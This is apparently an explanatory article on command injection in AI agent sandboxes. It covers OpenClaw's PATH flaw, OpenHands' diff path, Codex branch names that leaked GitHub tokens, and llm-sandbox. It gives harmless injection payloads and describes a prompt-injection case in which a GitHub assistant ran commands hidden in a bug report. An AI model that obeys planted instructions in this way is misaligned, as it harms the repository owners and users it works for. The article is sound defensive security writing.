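# Command injection vulnerabilities in containerised AI agent sandboxes

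## What is command injection, and why does an AI agent's sandbox have a shell?

Command injection is a software flaw that lets text meant as data act as part of a command. It has affected web applications for decades and now affects AI agents too. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, and receives the results. Many agents run their commands inside a container, a group of processes with its own view of files, users and network, to limit the harm from a mistaken or hostile command. Any environment meant to confine an agent's commands in this way is a sandbox. The orchestrator is the ordinary software around the model that receives its requests and starts the commands. The host is the machine that runs the containers and usually the orchestrator.

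Before passing on the model's command, the orchestrator usually adds a container name, a working directory, environment variables (named text values that a process receives when it starts) and sometimes a file path or the name of a code branch. Outsiders can influence some of these values. This is most dangerous when such a value reaches a shell, the program that turns lines of text into running commands, because a shell gives certain characters special meanings.

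### From tool call to process

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most agents share. The model receives a list of messages and returns a structured response. The software around it extracts the tool call (the requested action and its arguments), executes it, appends the output to the list and calls the model again. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, handles a command. OpenClaw first compares the command with a list of permitted ones and checks whether someone has approved it. It then sends the command straight to the host's shell or, if the command is sandboxed, into a container through `docker exec`, which starts a program in a running Docker container.

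Suppose a user asks how many lines of `notes.txt` mention an error. In a typical design the command travels like this:

1. The model writes a tool call with the text `grep error notes.txt | wc -l` in one of its fields. The orchestrator interprets the structure around that text. The text itself is still only a value.
2. The orchestrator supplies the rest of the call: `docker exec`, the option `-w /workspace` for the working directory, the container's name `box`, and then `sh -c` followed by the model's text. The directory, the name and any environment variables come from settings or from the user's request. If the orchestrator hands these over as separate items, the host's operating system starts `docker` with the items as they are. If it hands over one line of text, a shell on the host parses that line first.
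3. The Docker client interprets its own options and the container name. It asks the Docker service on the host to start whatever follows, in this case `sh` with two arguments.
4. The shell in the container, `sh`, is the first program to interpret the model's text as a command. It treats the vertical bar as an operator, starts `grep` and `wc`, and connects the output of one to the input of the other.
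5. `grep` receives two words from the shell and applies its own rules to them: one is the pattern and the other is the file to search.

The count then returns to the orchestrator, which appends it to the model's messages. A single character may pass through four or five interpreters on its way in, and a character that is harmless to one of them can be an instruction to the next.

### Why there is a shell at all

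The agent loop does not require a shell. An orchestrator could offer the model only narrow tools, such as one that reads a named file. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, carried out with permission in 2025, on a proprietary assistant that worked on GitHub bug reports. The assistant had both predefined functions for browsing files and a terminal tool that executed shell commands.

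Public code and documentation are full of shell commands, models write them readily, and one terminal tool that accepts them can replace dozens of narrow tools. Many of the commands models write also need a shell to handle pipes, wildcards such as `*.txt`, or redirection of output into a file. Docker requires the command given to `docker exec` to be an executable program, so a chained command such as `echo a && echo b` fails on its own. The documented way to run it is to pass the whole text to `sh -c`. An orchestrator that accepts pipelines from a model must therefore either start a shell or reproduce much of one.

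A smaller convenience of a shell is that it can load profiles. When started as a login shell, it reads startup files, such as `/etc/profile`, that set up a user's environment at login. These files often make compilers and language tools available by name, so developers might start the shell this way to let the agent find the same tools a person would.

### Command strings and argument lists

Step 2 can start a program from a command string or an argument list, and the difference is central to command injection. A command string is one piece of text that a shell parses into commands. An argument list contains the program name and its arguments as separate items, which are passed without shell parsing.

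Linux allows almost any character in a file name, so a file can bear the name `notes;echo MARK`, with one semicolon and one space. An orchestrator that wants to print this file with the program `cat` might paste the name into a command string:

`cat notes;echo MARK`

The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), part of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, requires the shell to break its input into words and operators first. An unquoted space or semicolon ends a word, and the semicolon also separates commands that run one after the other. The shell therefore finds two commands here. The first prints a file called `notes`, or an error if there is none. The second, `echo`, prints `MARK` and was chosen by whoever chose the file name.

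The same request as an argument list has two items:

`["cat", "notes;echo MARK"]`

Now `cat` receives a single fifteen-character argument and looks for a file with that name, and no program treats the semicolon as special.

Programming languages offer both forms, often under similar names. In Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser, the function `exec` starts a shell and `execFile` by default does not. Node.js' *Child process* documentation warns against ever passing unsanitised user input to `exec`. In Python's *subprocess* module, an argument list is generally preferred. Setting `shell=True` passes the text to `/bin/sh -c` instead, and the application is then responsible for quoting it correctly.

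However, an argument list doesn't prevent injection if the program it starts passes an argument to a shell. No shell on the host parses the list `["docker", "exec", "box", "sh", "-c", "cat notes;echo MARK"]`, but the shell in the container parses its last item as a command string. Such code can look safe in review because the orchestrator calls the recommended function.

### Quoting and variable expansion

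Quoting removes the special meaning of characters. In `cat 'notes;echo MARK'` the shell takes everything between the single quotes literally. If a value itself contains a single quote, that quote ends the quoted text early and the shell treats what follows as unquoted. Double quotes protect less because the dollar sign, the backquote and the backslash keep special meanings inside them, so `"$(echo MARK)"` still runs `echo` and inserts its output.

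Variable expansion is the step in which the shell replaces a name such as `$FILE` with the variable's value. According to The Open Group, it comes after the shell has recognised the operators, so a semicolon inside the value does not separate commands. If `FILE` holds `notes;echo MARK`, `cat "$FILE"` opens the file with that name. Without the double quotes, the shell would split the value at the space and `cat` would look for two files, `notes;echo` and `MARK`, which is a bug but does not run a second command.

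If the orchestrator instead inserts the value itself, in Python or JavaScript, while assembling the text, the shell receives a finished line in which nothing distinguishes the developer's semicolons from the outsider's. Two lines of source code can look much alike and still differ in this way.

### Environment inheritance and PATH

A process normally passes its environment variables to the processes it starts, and both Python and Node.js do this by default. A process started with `docker exec` inherits the variables set when the container was created. According to Docker's documentation, the `-e` option adds or overrides variables for that process only. A value set at creation can therefore reach every later command, including commands written without it in mind.

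The most important variable is PATH, which lists the directories the system searches for a program named without its location. In Docker's example, it is set to `/usr/local/sbin:/usr/local/bin:/usr/sbin:/usr/bin:/sbin:/bin`. To run `cat`, a shell checks its built-in commands and functions, then searches those directories in order and runs the first match. If someone adds `/workspace/tools` to the front of the list and puts a program called `cat` in that directory, that program runs instead of the usual one. A name that contains a slash, such as `/bin/cat`, skips the search, which is why Python's documentation recommends giving the program's full path.

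### How a value takes effect

A hostile value can take effect by three mechanisms, which call for different repairs.

The shell may treat part of the value as syntax, as it did with the semicolon above. This is command injection in the strict sense. CVE-2026-24763, a patched flaw in OpenClaw's Docker sandbox, is an example because a PATH value became part of a command string. A CVE number is the public identifier of one known vulnerability.

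Search-path hijacking changes which program the system finds. Pirch and colleagues point out that if a third-party extension can modify PATH, the agent may call a trusted tool by name and get a substitute. The value added to PATH can be an ordinary directory name, with no characters that are special to a shell.

A value can also change what a legitimate program does. As a harmless example, if a file is named `--version`, `cat --version` prints the version of `cat` instead of the file's contents on most Linux systems. The argument list `["cat", "--version"]` gives the same result. This flaw, in which text meant as a value acts as an option, is called argument injection. Some environment variables also change the behaviour of programs that read them. Eykholt and colleagues found a serious form of the problem in the GitHub assistant. Its terminal tool accepted only listed commands, refused certain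 dangerous options and disallowed redirection. The researchers could still run arbitrary commands because some permitted utilities had lesser-known features that start other programs.

### Where hostile values come from

The most direct source of malicious input is an authenticated user of the agent's interface, who may be allowed to set a working directory or an environment variable and can choose a malicious value. Since before AI agents, Docker has warned that a web server that creates containers on request needs especially careful parameter checks, because a crafted parameter could make Docker create arbitrary containers. In a second test, Eykholt and colleagues examined a platform on which users designed their own agents. A debugging interface let users run their own Python code on the platform's servers, with arbitrary arguments and without involving the model. Where users can already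 run code by design, the severity of a further flaw (usually scored from 0 to 10 under the CVSS standard) depends heavily on what else it lets them reach.

An attacker can supply input through a repository without having an account on the agent's interface. A coding agent works on a copy of a project whose contributors chose every file name, branch name and configuration value. Ordinary code in the orchestrator may put one of these into a command without the model ever reading it.

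Plugins and configuration files are a third source, which software tends to treat as trusted. Suwansathit and colleagues report that OpenClaw loads skills (packages of instructions that extend the agent) from a public registry and local directories, and treats them as trusted instructions. The researchers list installed plugins and the operator's configuration files among the entry points for attacks.

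The last source is the model itself after prompt injection, in which text the model reads causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. The attack on the GitHub assistant needed little access. An outsider who could only view code and open issues put instructions in a bug report, hidden in a link with no visible text. People viewing the page could not see them, but the assistant processed the raw text. When a repository owner tagged the report for the assistant, it ran the outsider's commands. Its developers had held that an owner who tags a report consents to whatever the agent then does. Eykholt and colleagues reject this, which seems reasonable, since the owner could not see what they were consenting to. Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as wholly untrusted, because making models resistant to such manipulation looks infeasible for the foreseeable future.

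An attacker can attack through the same repository in two ways, with a file name that the orchestrator mishandles or with a sentence that misleads the model. A model that resists manipulation better would help only against the misleading sentence.

### Container or host

An injected command runs wherever the shell that parsed it runs. For example, if a file is named `notes;echo MARK` and the orchestrator passes an argument list ending in `sh -c` and the string `cat notes;echo MARK`, the container's shell splits the string at the semicolon and runs both commands inside the container. If the orchestrator instead gives a host shell the line `docker exec box cat notes;echo MARK`, the host shell splits the line, so `cat notes` runs in the container but `echo MARK` runs on the host with the orchestrator's permissions.

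A container has its own files and its own view of processes, network interfaces and hostname, according to Docker's *What is a container?*. It shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that communicates with the hardware, so it is less strongly isolated than a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

Running a command in the container is therefore the less serious outcome, though the harm depends on what the container can reach. From inside the GitHub assistant's container, Eykholt and colleagues opened a connection to an outside server and found cloud storage with copies of other subscribers' repositories. A command run on the host can do more harm, especially if it can control the Docker service. That service runs with full administrator rights by default, and Docker notes that anyone who controls it can start a container with access to the host's entire file system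 and change the files without restriction.

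## How did the PATH variable inject commands into OpenClaw's Docker sandbox?

OpenClaw introduced CVE-2026-24763 while fixing a problem in its Docker sandbox, where the shell could not find extra tools that operators had installed. For about two weeks in January 2026, releases of OpenClaw, then named Clawdbot, solved this by inserting the value of PATH into the text that the container's shell parsed. Anyone who could control that value could add commands to that text.

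### Why custom tools disappeared

An operator can add tools to the container's image (the template from which Docker creates the container), for example in `/custom/bin`, and set PATH so that the shell searches there. OpenClaw then builds an argument list for `docker exec`. Before the flaw appeared, this list held each environment variable as a separate item after `-e`, followed by the container's name, `sh`, `-lc` and the model's command. `-lc` combines the usual `-c` with `-l`, which starts a login shell.

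The login shell undid the operator's setting:

1. Docker started `sh` with the PATH from the `-e` item, which included `/custom/bin`.
2. As a login shell, `sh` first ran the startup file `/etc/profile`, which could reset PATH to a minimal set of system directories.
3. `sh` then ran the model's command, searched only those system directories and reported that it could not find the tool.

This reset overwrote any value OpenClaw passed through `-e PATH`, so a fix had to set PATH after the profile reset it and before the model's command ran. The developers could have dropped the `-l` option, but the shell would then have skipped everything else the profile set up. An operator could add a script to `/etc/profile.d/`, a directory whose scripts the profile usually runs, and the project's troubleshooting notes later suggested this. For the general case, the developers put an assignment to PATH at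 the start of the command string.

### The line that pasted the value

The assignment arrived in change #873, Konyer's *fix: restore docker binds and PATH in sandbox exec*, which credits the contributor Aaron Konyer as co-author. Its central line is in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript:

```
const pathExport = params.env.PATH ? `export PATH="${params.env.PATH}:$PATH"; ` : "";
```

The function then put this text directly in front of the model's command. `export` is a shell command that sets a variable and passes it to programs the shell starts later.

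The backquotes in this line mark a JavaScript template, so JavaScript replaces `${params.env.PATH}` with the variable's value on the host, before any shell reads the line. JavaScript leaves the plain `$PATH` unchanged, and the container's shell later replaces it with the value that the profile has just set.

With ordinary input the result is correct. The change's own test used the PATH value `/custom/bin:/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin` and the command `echo hello`, which give this string:

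`export PATH="/custom/bin:/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:$PATH"; echo hello`

The shell now searches the custom directories before the profile's directories. A comment above the line explains this purpose and accurately describes the login shell.

The function also kept sending PATH through `-e`, so the value entered the container twice. The `-e` copy was safe because no shell parsed it, but the profile could overwrite it. The copy in the command string took effect after the profile ran, but passing through a shell made injection possible.

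The test required the last item of the list to equal the string above exactly, so it would have failed if a developer had later replaced this unsafe form by moving the value out of the string. Konyer's change added five tests of this function, and the only PATH value in them consists of ordinary directory names. Safe and unsafe versions of the function produce the same search path from such names.

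### How the shell parses a hostile value

Suppose someone sets PATH to this value, which contains two double quotes and a semicolon:

`/bin:/custom/bin"; echo "MARK`

JavaScript inserts it into the template, and the container's shell receives:

`export PATH="/bin:/custom/bin"; echo "MARK:$PATH"; echo hello`

The shell reads from left to right. The developer's first double quote opens a quoted passage, and the first double quote in the value closes it. The semicolon that follows is therefore outside any quotes and ends the `export` command. A new command, `echo`, begins. Its argument opens with the value's other double quote and closes with the one the developer had written to end the path. The developer meant the line to hold two commands, and the shell finds three. It prints:

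```
MARK:/bin:/custom/bin
hello
```

The quotes still pair up, so the shell reports no syntax error. The model's own command runs and returns its usual result. Here the marker makes the extra command visible, but a command that printed nothing would not appear in the output the model receives.

It might seem enough to remove double quotes from the value, or to put a backslash before each. A second value shows why it isn't:

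`/bin:$(echo MARK)`

The container's shell now receives:

`export PATH="/bin:$(echo MARK):$PATH"; echo hello`

This time the developer's quotes and semicolons are unchanged. But the shell still performs command substitution, written `$(...)`, inside double quotes. It runs `echo MARK` and uses the output, `MARK`, as the name of a directory to search, so only `hello` appears on the screen.

The developer could not put single quotes around the whole assignment, because the shell has to expand the `$PATH` at its end. The hostile value also relies on double quotes allowing expansion. Even a harmless value could go wrong here. If an operator had a directory named `/opt/tools$old`, the shell would normally expand `$old` to nothing and search `/opt/tools` instead.

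### Where the value comes from

The agent runs commands through a tool named `exec`. According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool* (2026), documentation from an affected version, each call must contain a `command` and may contain `env`, a set of environment variables that override existing ones. In a copy of OpenClaw's repaired code on Hugging Face, the function `buildSandboxEnv` combines the variables for a sandboxed call. It starts with a default PATH, then adds the variables the operator configured for the sandbox, and then those from the call. Later values replace earlier ones with the same name, so a PATH set in the call overrides the operator's.

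Clawdbot's *feat: add exec pathPrepend config*, made after #873, added another source of PATH entries. Its `tools.exec.pathPrepend` setting lists directories to put in front of whichever PATH is selected. The code that merges them splits the value at colons, trims spaces and drops duplicates, but lets quotes, semicolons and dollar signs through.

Since `buildSandboxEnv` always starts with a default PATH, the condition in the unsafe line would normally have been true. If the affected releases combined the variables in the same way, nearly every sandboxed command began with the pasted `export`, even on installations with no custom tools.

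The model normally writes the `exec` call. From version 2026.1.23, an authenticated client could also call tools directly over HTTP, subject to the operator's tool policy, according to OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026). In both cases the caller supplies both `env` and `command`, and the container's shell runs the command by design, so someone who controls both gains little by injecting commands through a quote in PATH.

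The flaw gives an attacker a new ability when they can set PATH but can't choose the command. For example, a service built on OpenClaw might run a fixed command and let its users set a few variables. Stored configuration is perhaps more worrying, because a hostile PATH saved there would affect later commands that other people requested. People other than the operator may have been able to change that configuration. By late January, the change log lists a setting that controls whether chat channels may change it, and a function that lets the agent's own tool for managing OpenClaw change parts of it. If either route reached the sandbox's variables, a single message could have set the PATH for every later call that did not set its own.

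OpenClaw already restricted PATH more tightly for commands it sent to nodes, which are other devices the user has paired with it. According to the same *Exec tool* page, nodes on macOS dropped any PATH that came with a call. Nodes without a graphical interface accepted one only if it added directories in front of the node's own PATH. The sandbox had no comparable rule, possibly because the developers expected the container to limit the damage from a bad value.

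### How the repair works

The repair keeps the assignment at the start of the command string but takes the value out of it. CVE Reports' *OpenClaw Command Injection* (2026) reproduces the lines that changed. The new code adds the value to the argument list as a separate environment variable, which the developers first named `CLAWDBOT_PREPEND_PATH` and, as the project changed its name, `OPENCLAW_PREPEND_PATH`. The command string now begins with a script that is the same for every call:

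`export PATH="${OPENCLAW_PREPEND_PATH}:$PATH"; unset OPENCLAW_PREPEND_PATH;`

This looks much like the unsafe version, including the dollar sign and braces, but the source code puts the text in single quotes, where JavaScript makes no substitutions. The braces reach the container unchanged, and the shell there interprets them.

The extra variable is necessary because the profile overwrites `PATH`. An ordinary profile would not normally change `OPENCLAW_PREPEND_PATH`, so its value is still there when the script runs. `unset` then deletes the variable so the model's command does not inherit it.

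With the first hostile value from above, the argument list now contains these two items, among others:

```
OPENCLAW_PREPEND_PATH=/bin:/custom/bin"; echo "MARK
export PATH="${OPENCLAW_PREPEND_PATH}:$PATH"; unset OPENCLAW_PREPEND_PATH; echo hello
```

The shell parses only the lower one. It finds three commands, `export`, `unset` and `echo hello`, whatever the variable contains. As with `$FILE` earlier, the shell expands the variable after separating the commands, so a double quote in the variable's value is an ordinary character and cannot close a quoted string.

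Command substitution fails for a similar reason. The shell looks for `$(` in the script's text but not in the results of an expansion. If the variable holds `/bin:$(echo MARK)`, `$(echo MARK)` becomes part of PATH as literal text and the command never runs. With either value, the shell prints only `hello`. PATH gains a directory that does not exist, which the shell skips when searching for programs.

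A shell parses an expanded value again only if a command causes it to, such as `eval` or a command that starts another shell with the value pasted into its command string. The constant script uses neither. If a build tool inside the container pasted PATH into its own command string, it would have the same flaw, which OpenClaw's repair would not prevent.

OpenClaw also changed its old test to require the constant script and added a new one. The new test supplies a PATH value containing a command substitution that would create an empty marker file. It checks that the value appears in the item for the new variable and nowhere in the command string. Neither test runs a shell, and none is needed because the fix works by keeping the value out of that string. The new test covers only PATH, so it would still pass if a developer later inserted another value into the command.

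The caller can also still choose the search order after the repair, so search-path hijacking remains possible. To prevent this for commands run outside the sandbox, on the host or on a node, OpenClaw now rejects any PATH supplied with the call, according to its current documentation. The repaired sandbox code on Hugging Face still accepts a PATH from the caller.

### Which versions contained the flaw

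Official records may overstate how far back the flaw goes. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, marks every version before 2026.1.29 as affected in its advisory *OpenClaw/Clawdbot Docker Execution has Authenticated Command Injection via PATH Environment Variable* (2026). The advisory gives the version that introduced the flaw as zero, which OSV uses when the starting point is unknown, so the range reflects a default rather than a finding about old releases.

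The project's history suggests a much shorter period. In change #873, the note about PATH is in a new section of the change log, directly above 2026.1.14. The later change log lists #873 under both 2026.1.14 and 2026.1.14-1, among lines from 15 January 2026. OSV's *CVE 2026 29610*, an entry on a different OpenClaw flaw, lists the upstream repository's release tags, which go from v2026.1.13 to v2026.1.14-1 with no v2026.1.14 between them. The first tagged release with the unsafe line was therefore most likely 2026.1.14-1. The line that the change removed shows that, just before the change, the function passed only the model's command to `sh -lc`.

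An operator running 2026.1.13 would thus get a warning about a flaw that this version probably does not contain. The error does little harm, since there are other good reasons to upgrade, but it would mislead anyone who used the advisory to work out how long the flaw existed or how many installations had it.

Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting clawdbot package, versions* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, credits the discovery of the flaw to Berk Dedekargınoğlu. GitHub reserved the CVE number on 26 January, eleven days after the change log entries. The change log section for the repaired release, 2026.1.29, dates from 30 January and contains six entries labelled "Security", none of which mentions this repair. Operators who relied on the change log to decide whether to upgrade had no notice of the flaw until 2 February, when the advisory came out together with the official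 record, MITRE's *Authenticated Command Injection in OpenClaw Docker Execution via PATH Environment Variable* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to that record two days later, which lists no known exploitation.

Release 2026.1.29 also renamed the project's package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, from `clawdbot` to `openclaw`. OSV lists 2026.1.29 as the fixed version of `clawdbot`, but Snyk's entry, dated 4 February, lists every version under the old name as affected, with no published fix. If Snyk is right, operators who kept updating `clawdbot` would have remained vulnerable without seeing an error message, and needed to install `openclaw` instead.

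### What an attacker needed

According to the advisory, the attack works only if the operator has enabled Docker sandbox mode and the attacker is an authenticated user who can set environment variables. The injected command runs inside the container.

The flaw affected only operators who had enabled the sandbox, the more cautious way to run commands. Without the sandbox, OpenClaw never built the vulnerable string, but turning the sandbox off would have been a poor way to avoid the flaw because the agent's commands would then have run directly on the host.

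To get a remote shell, a user with basic access also needs some way to influence PATH, so CVE Reports is too broad in saying that any such user could get one. Some installations didn't require a login, because until 2026.1.29 operators could run OpenClaw's gateway, the process that receives messages and requests, with authentication switched off. Anyone who could reach such a gateway over the network had the same access as the authenticated user in the advisory.

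The third limit is consistent with the code. The function returns an argument list, and according to the advisory, the effects occur in the container, where `sh` is the first program to parse the pasted value as shell text. The official record still rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. An injected command could read the container's files and environment variables, which may include passwords or access keys for other services.

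According to the advisory, the risk is also greater where the container is privileged or badly configured, and change #873 contains an example. Besides PATH, the change fixed the setting for bind mounts, which make the host's files or directories visible inside the container. The configuration in its test mounts the Docker socket, the local file through which programs send requests to the Docker service. If the socket was mounted and the injected command had permission to use it, the command could have taken control of the Docker service and reached the host's files through it.

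## How do file paths and branch names inject commands?

The hostile value in OpenClaw was a search path, which most users never set. Coding agents, however, work with file paths and branch names in every task. The orchestrator also puts many of them into its own commands, for example to show the user what has changed in a file. In February and March 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in two coding agents, OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex, and in llm-sandbox, a library for running model-written code. The flaws let a file path or branch name become shell syntax inside the container. The harm depended on who could choose the path or name, when a shell parsed it and what the container held at that moment.

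### OpenHands: a file path in a web request

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent with a web interface. A user who wants to see the agent's changes to a file requests a diff, a comparison of the old and new versions. The files are in the sandbox, so OpenHands has to run a command there to produce it. GCVE's *GHSA-7H8W-HJ9J-8RJW* (2026), a copy of the advisory on GitHub, reproduces the code that handled the request. The file's path travelled like this:

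1. The function that receives the web request took `path` as plain text and passed it on without checking it.
2. The runtime, the part of OpenHands that operates the sandbox, set the working directory and passed the path to a component called the Git handler. Git is the program that records a project's versions.
3. The Git handler inserted the path into a template: `python3 /openhands/code/openhands/runtime/utils/git_diff.py "{file_path}"`.
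4. A shell in the container parsed the finished line and started the helper script `git_diff.py`.
5. The helper pasted the path into a second command, `git show`, which prints a stored version of a file. It ran this text through Python's `subprocess.run` with `shell=True`, so another shell parsed the path.

Python's `format` function fills in the template before any shell receives the line, just as JavaScript filled in OpenClaw's. The double quotes around the placeholder keep a name with a space in one piece, but they don't stop a hostile name from injecting commands.

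Suppose the path is `notes"; echo "MARK`. With the script's location shortened, the container's shell receives:

`python3 git_diff.py "notes"; echo "MARK"`

It runs the helper on `notes` and then runs `echo`, whether or not a file with the full name exists.

The repair uses Python's `shlex.quote()`, which returns a value in a form that the shell reads as one literal word. The security company Miggo found that the patch applies it in two places, the Git handler and the helper. The first line now becomes:

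`python3 git_diff.py 'notes"; echo "MARK'`

Quoting the path only here would have left the flaw half repaired. The shell removes the single quotes and gives the helper the original path, including its double quotes. The old helper would then have built a line of roughly this form, in which `HEAD` stands for the latest recorded version:

`git show "HEAD:notes"; echo "MARK"`

Each shell strips one layer of quoting, so code that passes a value through two shells must quote it twice. The template's own double quotes also had to be removed. Single quotes are ordinary characters inside double quotes, so if the double quotes had stayed around the single-quoted path, the double quote in the path would still have ended the quoted string.

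The developers merged the patch on 9 March 2026, about two weeks before the advisory appeared, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-33718*, an AI-generated summary of the repair and the discussion around it. The official description in NVD's *CVE-2026-33718 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, mistakenly has the flaw both starting and ending in version 1.5.0, which would mean that no version was affected. The advisory lists every version before 1.5.0 as affected, which fits the repair, so "starting in" is probably a slip for "prior to". Because the advisory's range begins at zero, as OpenClaw's did, it does not establish when the flaw first appeared.

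The injected command ran as root, the administrator account, inside the container. It could read source code and any access keys stored there, and change any file the agent worked on. However, the advisory acknowledges that OpenHands users can already tell the agent to run commands. For them, the flaw mainly adds a way to run commands without going through the model. Assessors have given it conflicting severity scores.

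The flaw matters more if someone other than the user can supply the path. Wiz reports that an OpenHands maintainer raised one way this could happen. A browser will send this type of diff request when another website prompts it to, so a malicious page could trigger the request when a developer running OpenHands locally visits the page. The attack is harder than the maintainer suggested, because the page's author would also need the developer's conversation identifier, which is part of the request's address.

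The OpenHands advisory covers only an authenticated user who writes the request by hand, but an attacker might find it easier to supply the path through a repository. The interface would normally use the name of a changed file as the path, and a contributor may have chosen that name. If OpenHands passed such names on unchanged, a user could have triggered the injection just by opening the diff.

### OpenAI Codex: a branch name during setup

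A branch is a named line of work in a Git repository. To start a cloud task in Codex, a user chooses a repository and a branch and describes the work. Codex then creates a container, clones the repository (copies it from GitHub) and starts the model. To clone a private repository, the container needs an access token, a temporary key that lets Codex act on GitHub as the user.

Phantom Labs, the research team of the security company BeyondTrust, found that a shell parsed the branch name while the Codex container was being set up. According to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*, the injection occurred at the cloning step, when the container handled the GitHub token in plain text. Containers also had outbound internet access during setup by default, according to hasamba's forum summary of BeyondTrust's report in *AI Security*. An injected command could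 therefore read the token and send it to an outside server.

It also ran during the orchestrator's own setup, before the model had started work, so requiring the user to approve each of the agent's commands would not have stopped it.

According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*, BeyondTrust's researchers noticed a token that was briefly visible and soon expired, and looked for a way to extract it in time. They put a command into the branch field of the request that creates a task. They could then recover the token from the task's output or have the container send it to an outside server, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026).

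On its own, this test shows only that users could extract tokens for their own accounts. In a more serious attack, the researchers put the command into the name of a real branch, so that it ran when another person started a task on that branch. This required permission to create a branch in the shared repository, but no access to the victim's Codex account. They used Unicode characters to make the name look ordinary in the interface, and found that making the branch the repository's default increased the chance that someone would use it. By automating the process, they could take tokens from several users of one repository and use them before they expired.

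Codex can also review proposed changes when someone mentions it in a GitHub comment. The Hacker News (2026) quotes BeyondTrust's account of a test in which such a comment started a separate review container, which ran the command in the branch name. The token in that container was a GitHub Installation Access token, which represents the installed Codex application rather than an individual user.

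BeyondTrust named four affected products: the ChatGPT website, the Codex command-line program, its software development kit (a library for building on Codex) and its extension for code editors. The published accounts point to one flawed cloud service that an attacker could reach in several ways, rather than a flaw that ran commands on developers' own computers. The local programs stored login credentials on the developer's computer, in a file that Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens* identifies as `auth.json`. An attacker who already had access to that computer could use the credentials to send the same hostile request to OpenAI's servers.

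The container confined the injected command, but the token was valid outside it. By default, Codex requested broad access to repositories, automated workflows and, where an organisation had agreed, its private resources. BeyondTrust's chief security architect, Kinnaird McQuade, described the result as read and write access to the victim's "entire codebase", though that would be true only if the user had given Codex such wide access. Even so, a stolen token could expose code unrelated to the task, which is a strong reason to keep credentials out of containers where possible.

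OpenAI repaired the flaw in steps:

- BeyondTrust reported it on 16 December 2025, and OpenAI issued a first fix on 23 December.
- On 22 January 2026, OpenAI fixed the injection through GitHub branch names, a date that comes only from hasamba's summary.
- By 30 January, it had strengthened the escaping of shell text and restricted the tokens' access.
- On 5 February, it rated the flaw "Critical Priority 1", its most urgent class.
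- BeyondTrust published its findings on 30 March.

The Hacker News describes the flaw as patched "as of" 5 February, but the repairs seem to have been complete by the end of January. The gap between the first two fixes suggests that the December fix did not cover every route. Perhaps it dealt with the field in the web request and missed names that came from GitHub. Unlike with OpenHands, outsiders can't check this or see which command contained the name, because OpenAI has not published this part of its code.

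SiliconANGLE lists better input validation, stronger escaping and tighter limits on the tokens' exposure, scope and lifetime among the fixes. The token limits help even if the escaping is perfect, because they reduce what an attacker can steal with a command that reaches the container another way.

### Why such names seem safe

Branch names are easy to trust because Git has already checked them. Git forbids spaces, control characters, backslashes, colons, question marks, asterisks and opening square brackets in these names, among other things. According to its manual, the rules make names easier for shell scripts to handle and help when a script uses a name unquoted by mistake. A developer who read this could reasonably conclude that Git already prevents command injection through branch names.

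It has dealt with only part of it. Git's rules stop an unquoted name from splitting into several words at a space, or from turning into a list of files at an asterisk. But they don't forbid semicolons, dollar signs, quotation marks or vertical bars. Git therefore accepts a branch called `main;date`. If a script pastes that name into a command without quotes, the shell receives:

`git checkout main;date`

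The command switches to the branch `main` and then runs `date`, which prints the current date. Git's ban on spaces in branch names makes longer commands harder to write, but BeyondTrust found a way around it. Linux restricts file names even less, excluding only the slash and the zero byte.

Even when users choose a branch or file from a menu of seemingly fixed options, another program can send the server any text in the same field. The menu's entries may also come from a repository that outsiders can edit. Identifiers that the system generates itself, such as those of containers, have also caused injections, though they can seem safer.

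Ordinary use rarely exposes the mistake, because nearly all real names consist of letters, digits, dots, dashes, underscores and slashes, which behave the same in safe and unsafe code. Spaces are the common exception in file names. A developer who gets a bug report about a space will often add double quotes, which fix the reported bug but don't prevent injection.

GCVE's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via promptEditor.ts* (2026) describes the same pattern in a command that opens an editor. According to the record, the file path is inside double quotes but could still contain a command substitution, as the PATH value could in OpenClaw. The record is labelled "Disputed", so it is weaker evidence of a real vulnerability than the OpenHands case.

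### Three ways for a name to cause harm

Code that prevents shell injection through file paths and branch names can still mishandle them in two other ways, and the same check will not stop all three problems.

| | Command injection | Path traversal | Argument injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless example | `notes;echo MARK` | `../notes` | `--version` |
| What gives the name its special meaning | The shell | The operating system, when it looks up the file | The program that receives the name |
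| Does correct shell quoting stop it? | Yes, if the code quotes for every shell | No | No |
| Does an argument list stop it? | Yes, unless a later program passes the name to a shell | No | No |
| What the code has to check | That no shell parses the name as syntax | That the final location is permitted | That the program cannot read the name as an option |

The library llm-sandbox had both of the first two flaws. The project describes itself as a lightweight environment for running model-written code in isolation (Ecosyste.ms, *LLM Sandbox*). *llm-sandbox is vulnerable to Command Injection*, published by the security company Aikido on 25 February 2026, covers versions 0.0.1 to 0.3.34. Developers write their own applications around the library, so a hostile path might come from a user's upload in one application and from a file name chosen by the model in another.

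Aikido reports that the library put file paths into shell commands for container operations without proper quoting. As an illustration, suppose a program creates a directory by adding a name to `mkdir -p /sandbox/`. The name `out;echo MARK` gives:

`mkdir -p /sandbox/out;echo MARK`

The shell creates `/sandbox/out` and then prints `MARK`. Because the name is unquoted, an attacker does not need to close a quotation first. The same code also fails on harmless names such as `my files`, for which it would create two directories, `/sandbox/my` and `files` in the current working directory.

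Aikido also found that the library did not check destinations when it copied files into a container. In a path, two dots mean the parent directory. If a program is supposed to copy files only into `/sandbox` and someone supplies the destination `../etc/notes`, the combined path is `/sandbox/../etc/notes`. The operating system goes into `/sandbox`, back up one level and into `/etc`, so the file ends up at `/etc/notes`.

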